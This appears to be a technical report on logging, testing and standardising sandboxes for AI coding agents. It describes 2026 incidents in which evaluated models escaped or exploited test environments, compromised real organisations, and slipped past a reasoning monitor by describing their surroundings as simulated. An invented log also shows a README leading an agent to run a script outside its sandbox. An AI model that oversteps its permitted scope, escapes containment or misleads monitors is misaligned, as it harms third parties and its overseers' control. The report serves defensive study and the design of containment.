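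OpenTelemetry's AI-specific attributes are all marked "Development", so their names can still change. The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, which named the model's supplier, with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. OpenTelemetry tells developers of tools built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep their existing names by default and offer the newest ones through a setting. This keeps old dashboards working, but two tools that follow these instructions can still use different names for the same fact.

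OpenTelemetry has moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, according to its *Moved* notice. The move happened in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), and the new repository had no official release by 21 August. A stable version looks unlikely before the end of the year.

Claude Code partly follows the conventions. It names its spans `claude_code.tool` and `claude_code.llm_request` but copies some values into the standard attributes, including the outdated `gen_ai.system`. It exports nothing to the customer until someone turns telemetry on, and traces need a further setting. Anthropic warns that tracing is in beta and that span names may change between releases. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, uses Claude Code as its example of a program whose records may need translating. By early 2026, Codex and Gemini CLI could also export OpenTelemetry records,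 mostly under their own event names.

### What the conventions lack for containment

The `execute_tool` span has no attribute for the isolation level, the policy in force, the rule that allowed the call, the person who approved it or the credential it used. OpenTelemetry's general conventions can identify a container but don't show whether gVisor or the host's kernel handled its system calls.

A refused call doesn't fit the span well, because the span describes a tool's execution and a refused tool never executes. Claude Code records each acceptance or rejection in a separate event, `tool_decision`. Codex has included the sandbox and approval policies in the event that opens a session. These additions are sensible, but each supplier has made its own.

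Operators also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and the conventions mark some attributes as useful for choosing that sample. A sample is enough for measuring speed but not for an audit. If a company keeps a random tenth of its traces, there is a 90% chance that it discarded the one it later needs.

An administrator can fill some of the gaps by hand. Claude Code attaches custom labels to every event, so the administrator could add one such as `sandbox.profile=strict`. But that label would record the intended setting, so it would stay the same even if the sandbox failed to start.

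### A short run as a log

Suppose a developer runs Claude Code with its optional sandbox turned on and asks it to fix a failing test. The administrator has enabled event logs that include tool details and version numbers, but has left prompt text redacted. The invented log below uses Claude Code's real event names, slightly shortened.

```
10:02:11  user_prompt    prompt=<REDACTED>  prompt_length=58
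10:02:14  api_request    model=claude-sonnet-5
10:02:15  tool_decision  Bash  accept  source=config
                         npm test
10:02:21  tool_result    Bash  success=false  4310 bytes
10:02:26  tool_result    Read  success=true   2875 bytes
                         node_modules/fastdate/README.md
10:02:33  tool_decision  Bash  accept  source=user_temporary
                         sh node_modules/fastdate/report.sh
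                         dangerouslyDisableSandbox=true
10:02:35  tool_result    Bash  success=true   3 bytes
10:02:41  tool_decision  Bash  reject  source=user_reject
                         git push --force
```

The agent ran the test, read a package's README and then asked to run a script from that package outside the sandbox. The user approved the script but refused the push that followed. An outside auditor with only this log could answer some of the obvious questions.

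| Question | Answerable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and harness version ran? | Yes | The events include both |
| Which commands did the agent request? | Yes | Tool details are on |
| What did the user ask for? | No | Only the length of the prompt remains |
| Which rule allowed `npm test`? | No | `config` covers several possible sources |
| Was `npm test` confined? | No | The log has no record from the sandbox itself |
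| Who let the script run unconfined? | Mostly | Somebody using this account chose "Yes" |
| What did the script read or send? | No | The log has one command and the size of its output |
| Did the README hijack the agent? | No | The log has the file's path but not its text |
| Did the user refuse anything? | Yes | The forced push |
| Did the sandbox block anything? | No | A blocked file read might appear only as a failed test |

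An event marked `config` doesn't show which of several possible sources applied. Anthropic lists project settings, personal rules, company policy, command-line flags, the permission mode, an earlier grant and inherently safe tools. Claude Code also reports `config` when the request for permission itself fails.

The `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` value records the agent's request to run a command outside the sandbox, so its absence from the `npm test` line doesn't show that the command ran inside the sandbox. The value would also be absent if the sandbox had failed to start and Claude Code had continued without it.

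A record from the company's own network equipment would help a great deal:

```
10:02:34  laptop-114 -> files.example.net:443   1.9 KB sent
```

The auditor now knows that the laptop sent about two kilobytes to an unfamiliar address while the script was running. AWS's log might show someone using the developer's key from another country at 10:09. These records are strong evidence that the script leaked the key, although none of them contains the stolen data. Claude Code's sandbox proxy couldn't have recorded the traffic, because the script ran outside the sandbox.

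### Tamper evidence

An auditor also has to consider who could have changed the log. Claude Code keeps session transcripts in the developer's home folder. A sandboxed command can't write there by default, but the script in the example ran with all of the developer's permissions and could have edited the transcripts. Sending events to another machine helps, because a later intruder on the laptop can't recall events already sent. Claude Code sends events every five seconds by default, so a program that killed Claude Code quickly might stop it from sending the last few.

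Developers can create gaps in the log. An administrator can lock the address where Claude Code sends its records, but Anthropic notes that a developer can still turn off a whole category of records unless the administrator has locked that setting too. Claude Code numbers its events, which may help reveal missing ones, but the numbering restarts with each process, so a resumed session can repeat numbers even if no one has altered the log.

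A hash chain gives stronger evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same fingerprint. The log server stores each record *r*ₙ with a hash *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ), calculated from the previous hash and the new record. If someone deletes the approval at 10:02:33, every later hash stops matching.

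Whoever controls the server could recalculate the whole chain, so the company has to regularly store the latest hash somewhere that person can't change it, such as with an outside auditor. Even then, the chain only protects records once they enter it. It can't show that the harness reported events accurately or that every event reached the chain. OpenTelemetry's AI spans define no attributes for hashes or signatures, so a company that wants this protection has to add it where it stores the logs.

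### Retention and privacy

Logs have to be kept for longer than it takes to notice a problem, which was a long time in some of the 2026 incidents. Some laws also set minimum retention periods. A company could reasonably keep brief records of decisions, commands and connections for a long time, and full prompts and results for a much shorter time.

Claude Code can log every model request in full, but this takes a lot of space because each request contains the conversation so far. If a run makes 100 requests and each adds 2 KB, the new material totals 200 KB, but the logged requests total 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 KB, about 50 times as much. By default, Claude Code cuts off each logged copy at about 60 KB, so in this example the copies after about the 30th would be incomplete. It can write complete copies to disk instead.

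Privacy is harder to deal with than storage. A complete record of a coding session can contain source code, customer data and angry remarks the developer typed. If the agent prints a file of keys, the log will contain them too, which makes it worth stealing. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving prompts and outputs out by default. For production systems that need them, it suggests storing the content separately, under its own access controls, with a reference in the trace. The project has not yet defined a common way to write that reference.

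Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork have opposite logging defaults. Claude Code redacts prompts and omits commands unless an administrator chooses to include them. Once an administrator has set up Cowork's export, it always includes prompts, tool details and the user's email address, and Anthropic leaves customers to filter these in their own log systems. Cowork's default is more useful to an investigator, but it also gives users more reason to want to know what is logged. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open research question.

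Stored text can also expose an agent that later reads it to prompt injection. After its phishing exercise, Anthropic shared the prompt that had worked in its internal Slack, where someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text. A company that asks an agent to search its audit logs runs the same risk, because those logs may contain the injection that caused the incident.

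### Common transport, different contents

Suppliers are converging on how to send records. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) reports that the larger coding agents can export records through OpenTelemetry's protocol, and that Datadog, Grafana and others build dashboards on its AI conventions. Groves works at Datadog, so he has an interest in the conventions succeeding, but a shared protocol still lets a company collect events from several agents in one place.

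The names inside those events are less standardized. Panther, which sells security monitoring, maintains a schema just for Claude Code and Cowork. A customer who adds another supplier's agent will probably need another schema.

Suppliers agree least on what to record about containment. Willison's prototypes log network requests, and Strands Box keeps a combined history. Claude Code records approvals in detail but does not record which rule led to an automatic approval. An auditor who can read one of these logs would still have to ask the next supplier which isolation level was in use and whether the sandbox had started.

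Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex includes an importer for Claude Code's sessions, which shows that one product can read another's records. An auditor could try to read the same transcripts, but Anthropic treats their format as internal and changes it between versions, so any release could break an audit tool that relied on it.

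## Testing whether a sandbox holds

Logs help an investigator after a sandbox has failed, but a test should find the weakness earlier. To design one, the tester first has to know what the sandbox is supposed to do. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds complains that "sandboxed" means a Docker container to one team, a microVM to another and a read-only folder to a third. A passed test could therefore mean something different for each team.

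### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

The taxonomy gives such claims a common form. Its seven layers are isolation from the host, limits on memory and other resources, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records. Control over actions covers what an agent may do with access it legitimately has, such as whether it may delete a production database it can reach.

A scorer rates the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. For the network, open access scores 0. A proxy scores 1 if it is set only through an environment variable, which programs can ignore, and 2 if the sandbox redirects all traffic through it. A filter in the kernel scores 3, and a sandbox with no network device scores 4 because there is nothing to bypass.

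The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, adds a granularity scale from 0 to 3. An on/off switch scores 1, a list of allowed or forbidden items scores 2, and a rule that inspects each request, for example to allow downloads but not deletions, scores 3. The guide therefore rates removing the network device as 4.1, meaning very strong but coarse.

A product's fingerprint is its strength scores listed in order. georgebuilds scores E2B at 4/4/4/2/1/-/1. The high scores at the start are due to E2B's microVM. E2B gets a 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in environment variables, and the dash means that E2B doesn't try to control actions.

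The guide also has rules for turning these scores into a verdict on each of seven threats. Data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials each have a strength of at least 2. To steal data, an agent has to read something valuable and send it out, so a weakness in any of the three layers can be enough. Of the four fingerprints in the announcement, only the one for nono, a local sandbox, passes. E2B, Claude Code and a tool called Leash each score 1 for credentials, so they count as partial.

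The rule doesn't account for granularity, so a sandbox that leaks can pass. Claude Cowork, with its virtual machine, network proxy and credentials kept on the host, would probably have met all three thresholds, yet it leaked files to a destination on its allowlist. A strength score measures only how hard a limit is to bypass, so a tester also has to check whether the limit is in the right place.

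### What the published scores rest on

The project has scored 26 products, including Codex, Cursor, Docker's sandbox and Google's Agent Sandbox. Its GitHub repository holds the score cards, the reasons for each score and a label for the evidence, which can be hands-on testing, source code, official documentation or something weaker. Coder's chief executive writes in his TechRadar column that nearly every entry rests on documentation rather than testing, though he gives no exact count. The scoring guide says such scores are preliminary and should not be treated as a security audit.

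Some of the scoring rules also inflate products' scores. A fingerprint describes what a product can do once configured, and gives the default in a note. Claude Code therefore gets a 3 for isolation, although users have to turn its sandbox on. If a product has several modes, the scorer uses the strongest, so a buyer learns little from the score for Agent Sandbox, whose isolation depends on the cluster.

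Claude Code's score of 3 seems to conflict with another rule, which caps a layer's score at 1 if the product has an escape hatch. Claude Code has one, because a user can approve a command to run outside the sandbox. Either the scorer assumed that an administrator had removed this option, or the score is too high.

The project offers a small program, `ast-probe`, that a tester runs inside a sandbox to replace such judgments with measurements. It might open a protected file for writing and close it without changing anything, or try a direct connection that ignores the proxy. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* ranks the probe's results above documentation, but notes that the probe mistakes some virtual machines for an unprotected computer, can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and can't score credentials if the test environment contains none.

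Most of those errors make a sandbox look weaker than it is. A more important limit is that the probe runs a fixed set of harmless checks. It can find a connection that should have been closed, but it doesn't search for unknown flaws in the software that keeps connections closed.

### When two products don't add up

No product on the list covers all seven layers well, so georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. Suppose a developer combines a microVM with a gateway that filters traffic and adds keys to requests. The scores below are invented.

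| Setup | Files | Network | Credentials | Data theft addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVM alone | 2 | 1 | 0 | No, only partly |
| Gateway alone | 0 | 3 | 4 | No, only partly |
| Higher score at each layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Both, but traffic can bypass the gateway | 2 | 1 | 4 | No, only partly |
| The same, with keys left in the microVM | 2 | 1 | 0 | No, only partly |

The microVM scores 1 for network because it relies on programs to follow a proxy environment variable, which the developer sets to the gateway's address. When the agent runs `npm install`, npm follows the setting and the gateway checks its requests. But a malicious script in one of the packages can ignore the setting and send a customer list from the workspace directly to an attacker's server. The gateway's strength of 3 doesn't help because the gateway never receives that traffic.

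To earn the 3, the developer has to configure the host to drop all traffic from the microVM except traffic to the gateway. A credential proxy scores 4 for credentials because real keys never enter the sandbox, but installing one doesn't delete a key already in an environment variable there.

Following the guide's rules would reveal the mistake. The guide gives an optional proxy a 1, however sophisticated it is, and recommends running the probe inside the combined environment. Taking the higher score is a reasonable way to shortlist products that might work together, but a tester should then score the assembled sandbox as one system.

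### OpenAI's package service

In 2026, several organisations accidentally found out how well their test environments contained an agent. All of them were measuring models' hacking ability with some or all of the usual safeguards off, so the models were skilled and unusually free to try things. These incidents were therefore harsher tests than most companies would design.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it could install software through an OpenAI-hosted package service that did. Previously unknown vulnerabilities in that service provided a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI also monitored the reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in the evaluations that used this sandbox.

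In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the service to exchange messages and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the service broke down on 4 July, the security team found that agents had taken control of it. The team rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

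Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the renewed internet access, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

In its early July repair, OpenAI closed the routes it had found but left the sandbox dependent on the same kind of service. A check that the old routes no longer worked would have passed, but testers would have learned very little from it about the new route.

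OpenAI later removed the package service from that research environment, required every workload there to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. High-risk workloads now have two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. When a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation, OpenAI also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

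OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. Even when an alert reached a person in June, that person let the evaluation continue.

### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had a simpler fault. Some of its environments that were supposed to be offline had a working internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and nobody had checked every connection.

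Anthropic began checking its runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

According to a letter published by the office of US Rep. Casar, nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair, since Anthropic concedes that checking the connections before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped expose the fault sooner.

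The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed for more than six months. While gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found more runs that had had internet access, and one of them contained this incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A Meta spokesperson also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (CNN, quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI's incident in these tests was separate from the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI (quoted in Willison 2026) and Anthropic both describe an exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real website,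 so they may have used the same exercise.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was available by mistake. The company told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape" and that it had no current open issues. It has a point about the escape, because the models used a connection that was already open. But a developer who paid for an offline test environment didn't get one, and a probe could have found this kind of failure in seconds.

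An allowlist can go wrong in a similar way. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) attributes another incident, involving a model from Moonshot AI, to an allowlist that permitted too much. A tester who checked only that the list worked as written would have missed the fault.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to keep the keys for the model's service outside it, and to monitor each run live. It also asks them to confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the sandbox. Anthropic follows the same practices internally. When it reviewed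 its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that block actions live worked reliably, but the offline monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model's output repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A sealed network connection would have stopped the package regardless.

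### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and the institute counted 19 such actions in all. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

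According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the models' safeguards, and nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. The sandbox lacked a limit on which outside systems the agents could affect. The institute ended the tests, quarantined the environments, disabled access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

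A tester could have correctly reported that this network boundary worked as configured, because the problem was the configuration AISI had chosen. When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic now works out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. It also wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions that may be false. These instructions don't replace egress control, because they work only if the agent follows them.

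### Scoring a sandbox from the outside

Coder's chief executive tried to work out a fingerprint for OpenAI's environment from the few details the company had made public. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said that the network only allowed package installation through an internal service.

He could not score isolation because OpenAI hadn't named the mechanism, and he found nothing about resource limits or files. He estimated 2 for the network and 0 or 1 for credentials. He also estimated 0 or 1 for control over actions, because OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test. He called the records partial. He concluded in TechRadar that data theft couldn't be marked as addressed under the taxonomy's rule, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the necessary facts.

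On his own estimates, though, the missing facts don't affect the answer, because a credential score below 2 rules out a pass whatever the score for files. But his credential estimate was weak. He based it on the stolen credentials that agents used at Hugging Face, and OpenAI later reported that agents had found credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the public internet. The taxonomy's credential layer covers only secrets the agent can reach inside its sandbox. A better reason for a low score, also in OpenAI's later report, is that many sandboxes had held a shared credential for the package service. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads a few days before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

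He also estimated the network at 2, which is enough to meet the taxonomy's data theft rule, but this boundary failed. The score describes the type of control and can't show whether the software behind it has an undiscovered flaw.

The technical report of 26 August makes some scoring easier because OpenAI says in it that each run had its own container, with its network controlled separately. Under the scoring guide, scorers assume a 2 for isolation when a supplier mentions containers but doesn't name a stronger mechanism. OpenAI still doesn't give memory or processor limits for the environment or list the files a container could read.

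The chief executive found two gaps in the taxonomy itself. It has no layer for responding after containment fails, such as a kill switch or automatic replacement of stolen keys. It also scores whether records exist, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. OpenAI's history supports both criticisms, though it suggests that slow warnings aren't the only problem. A fuller test would also check what staff do after a warning, including whether they have the authority to stop a run.

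Independent reviews supply only some of the missing information. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published 91 pages on the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reports. That week excludes the warnings in May and June and most of the later activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for information about those periods. Anthropic's agreement is broader and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

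A company's first account of an incident can also be wrong, so a sandbox score based on one should be provisional. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about Claude's beliefs and concluded that its models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence.

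### Why a pass expires

A sandbox that passes a test may fail one months later, even if nobody has deliberately weakened it. OpenAI points out that gaps appear through human error, or through several changes that seem unrelated to security. Unchanged software can also become unsafe when someone publishes a flaw in it. One machine in the July incident was running a Linux kernel with a recently published vulnerability.

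Improving models are another reason to retest a sandbox. A failed escape attempt shows only that a particular model didn't find a way out in the time it had. A better model may find a flaw that was there all along, which is roughly what happened to the sandbox OpenAI had validated. A company may not notice that it needs a new test, because its supplier can switch a general model name to a newer release.

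Anthropic therefore wants outside evaluators to have a model attack the sandbox before they test that model in it. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, under instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. SandboxEscapeBench is a similar exercise in benchmark form that measures how well models can break out of containers when told to try.

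A sandbox test has to push the model to attack the sandbox. OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the evaluation that led to the July incident. Those protections help customers, but a sandbox tested with them on might pass only because the model never attacked it. Similarly, in a simulation of one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models showed more restraint, but that would not make a weak sandbox any stronger.

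The number of attempts also matters. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, a trial of ten runs would have about a 43% chance of showing nothing wrong. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of including one. These figures are rough because the runs used different models and tasks.

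Trying one connection from inside the affected environments at Irregular would have revealed the open network. Direct checks like this are quick enough to run every time a sandbox starts, and they can also test for access to forbidden files and stray keys. They would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, because finding those required a capable attacker. Attack tests take longer, so it makes sense to repeat them when the model, the sandbox or a service it can reach changes. OpenAI is working towards running them continuously with its own models. Anyone who reports a pass should name the model, the configuration and the date, because the result may not hold after the model or configuration changes.

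## Finding what standards bodies and laws require

A company that buys or builds agents may prefer to cite an official document instead of writing its own containment requirements. The document helps only if a supplier could fail to meet it. One way to judge this is to check whether it specifies an isolation level, an interface for requesting or controlling a sandbox, what a log must contain, and a test. The requirement "Run agents in a sandbox" specifies none of these, because even a restricted process that can read the whole disk counts as a sandbox. "Run downloaded code behind its own kernel, and show that a direct connection to the internet fails" specifies an isolation level and a test.

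### NIST's agent initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidelines that many security teams follow. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked industry how to secure agents. According to MeriTalk, CAISI asked which risks are unique to agents, which defences work, and how to test, monitor and constrain agents in practice. It also asked about least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs), rolling back an agent's actions, and models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has hijacked them. Good answers would give a standards body much of what it needs to write a containment standard.

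CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, before the answers were due. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that the market will fragment and adoption will be slow if agents can't work reliably with outside systems. The initiative's three parts are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement doesn't mention sandboxes or isolation. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that the agency is developing security evaluations to inform protocol design and help consumers compare products. Those could one day include a sandbox test, but NIST doesn't describe one there.

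In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. Agreed names for attacks would help a tester report which ones a sandbox has withstood, but a developer couldn't learn from them how to build a sandbox.

### The October practices for training and evaluation

The closest US guidance to a sandbox standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST published on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term.

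The agencies advise operators to limit an agent's access to what its task needs and, where possible, to discard infrastructure after one use. They also recommend a strict network allowlist where possible, with any necessary traffic going through a monitored gateway. Operators should look for ways an agent could persist after its run or communicate without permission, especially channels through which it could copy a model's weights. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

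OpenAI's evaluation sandbox in July nearly followed the agencies' network advice, but agents still escaped through its package service. The agencies' recommendation to have both people and models attack the controls before relying on them fits this case better, and might have led someone to attack the package service before the agents did. At Irregular, where the connection was open, an enforced allowlist would probably have been enough.

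The agencies don't specify how long such an attack should last, how capable the attacking model should be or what counts as a pass, so two operators could both follow the advice and learn very different amounts about their sandboxes.

The technical controls also don't specify an isolation level, so a laboratory can follow the advice on single-use infrastructure by using either a fresh container or a fresh microVM for each run. After the incident, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM, which is stricter than the government's advice.

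The guidance on restarting agents is more concrete. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should first confirm that monitors, logging, egress allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. A company could turn that list into a short set of automatic checks. The article also quotes an assessment that this is the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. That seems right, although none of the ten technical controls contains the word "sandbox".

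The agencies count an event as a "control incident" only if the agent took a significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed and so falls outside the definition. The Claude Cowork leak, which began with instructions in a malicious file, would not qualify. The same network rule can stop both kinds of action, but a company that reported only control incidents would leave out many of its sandbox failures.

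The advice is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents with little supervision. The agencies say the practices "may also apply" to deployers, so an ordinary company using a coding agent has to decide how much of the advice is meant for it.

### Control overlays that don't yet cover agents

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as event logging and penetration testing. An overlay selects controls for one kind of system and can fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could turn general advice into requirements that an assessor can check, for example by specifying which code needs a separate kernel.

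That overlay is some way off. NIST first aimed to publish a draft of the first overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In a January outline, NIST (2026) instead planned the first drafts for April to June 2026, starting with predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. The agent volume was last of five, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed agents only as proposed use cases and had no draft.

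The January outline gives some idea of what an agent overlay might contain. NIST's candidate controls for predictive AI include process isolation, preventing data from leaving, event logging and penetration testing, which cover most of what a sandbox buyer needs. But the process isolation control requires only a separate execution domain for each process, which any modern operating system provides, so even an unconfined `npm install` would meet it. NIST would have to tailor the control to make it useful for agents.

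### Identity

NIST has made more progress on identity, which covers who an agent is, whom it acts for and what authority it has. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked how companies might identify agents and which standards could be adapted. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the candidates included OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with a limited token instead of the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives a running program an identity it can prove.

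In an August post, NIST used the comments it had received to describe current practices that are unsafe for agents. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, lists sharing a person's credentials with an agent, issuing long-lived keys, and letting a local agent use all of its user's permissions. NIST also warns about approval fatigue.

NIST suggests using a hardened runtime or a strict container sandbox to limit what a local agent can reach. This is the closest its identity work comes to naming an isolation level.

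*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and one from the research organization MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes the principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter. This is a useful requirement, but it doesn't specify which facts the log should include, such as whether the sandbox was running.

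These controls overlap with containment but can't replace it. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, short-lived keys with narrow permissions would have been less useful to a thief, but Claude Code could still have sent them out.

NIST's identity work isn't finished either. NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, but Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and the project will end with a practice guide that describes example systems and how NIST's lab built them from commercial products. NIST has not announced an equivalent guide for building a sandbox.

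### Industry groups

The Frontier Model Forum names sandboxing, file scope and network egress policy as the controls that determine what an agent can reach. For the underlying infrastructure, it refers readers to existing security frameworks, including SP 800-53. But it repeats one rule that a developer could apply directly, which is to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. A coding agent breaks this rule if it works on private source code, reads strangers' packages and has an open network connection. Codex closes the network by default, which removes the third condition, but the developer then needs another way to install packages.

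The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also published version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* on 20 March 2026. The paper came from the coalition's workstream on secure design patterns for agents.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, goes further on isolation. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, lists unexpected code execution as a separate risk and recommends sandboxed containers with strict limits, including on network access. This specifies a level of isolation, but only as advice, and containers are weak isolation for a hosted service with many customers.

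OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which the security company Zenity developed and donated, according to Hayes (2026) in *Three Standards Bodies Are Writing the Rules for Agent Infrastructure*, an article that appears to be machine-written. The standard defines hooks at points in an agent's execution where a policy program from any vendor can intervene. With common hooks, vendors would not have to write a separate integration for each harness. But like other checks on commands, the hooks still need a sandbox underneath.

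Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), an open specification that Herman Errico published in 2026, works at the same point. An AARM system intercepts each action before it runs, decides whether to allow it based on the action and what happened earlier in the session, and then writes a tamper-evident receipt. Unlike most of the other documents, AARM sets minimum requirements for calling a product compliant. Errico also describes four places to put the check, from a gateway for tool calls to a monitor in the kernel, and notes that they offer different degrees of trust. A kernel monitor can detect system calls that a gateway misses, so a buyer couldn't tell from the word "compliant" alone how much protection a product provides.

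The Agentic AI Foundation hosts software and protocols but does not issue security guidance. Hayes lists four projects, none of which is a sandbox: MCP; goose, an open-source agent; AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions; and agentgateway, which can restrict the tools an agent may call through MCP. Google's gVisor and Agent Substrate are going to the CNCF, so different foundations will host the main protocol for calling tools and some of the leading sandboxing software.

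Hayes argues that OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation are converging on a unified stack, though he concedes they don't formally coordinate. His main evidence is that both NIST and the foundation rely on MCP. That is a fair sign that they agree on how agents call tools, but it doesn't show whether they agree on where the tools run.

### The four answers side by side

| Document | Isolation level | Interface | Log contents | Test |
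|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent initiative | No | Supports open agent protocols, none for sandboxes | No | Evaluations planned |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Not in the technical controls | No | Evidence to keep, in general terms | Attack the controls first; no pass mark |
| NIST's identity tenets | No | Builds on existing identity protocols | Tamper-evident record of actions | Example systems to follow |
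| NIST's agent overlay | No draft | No draft | No draft | No draft |
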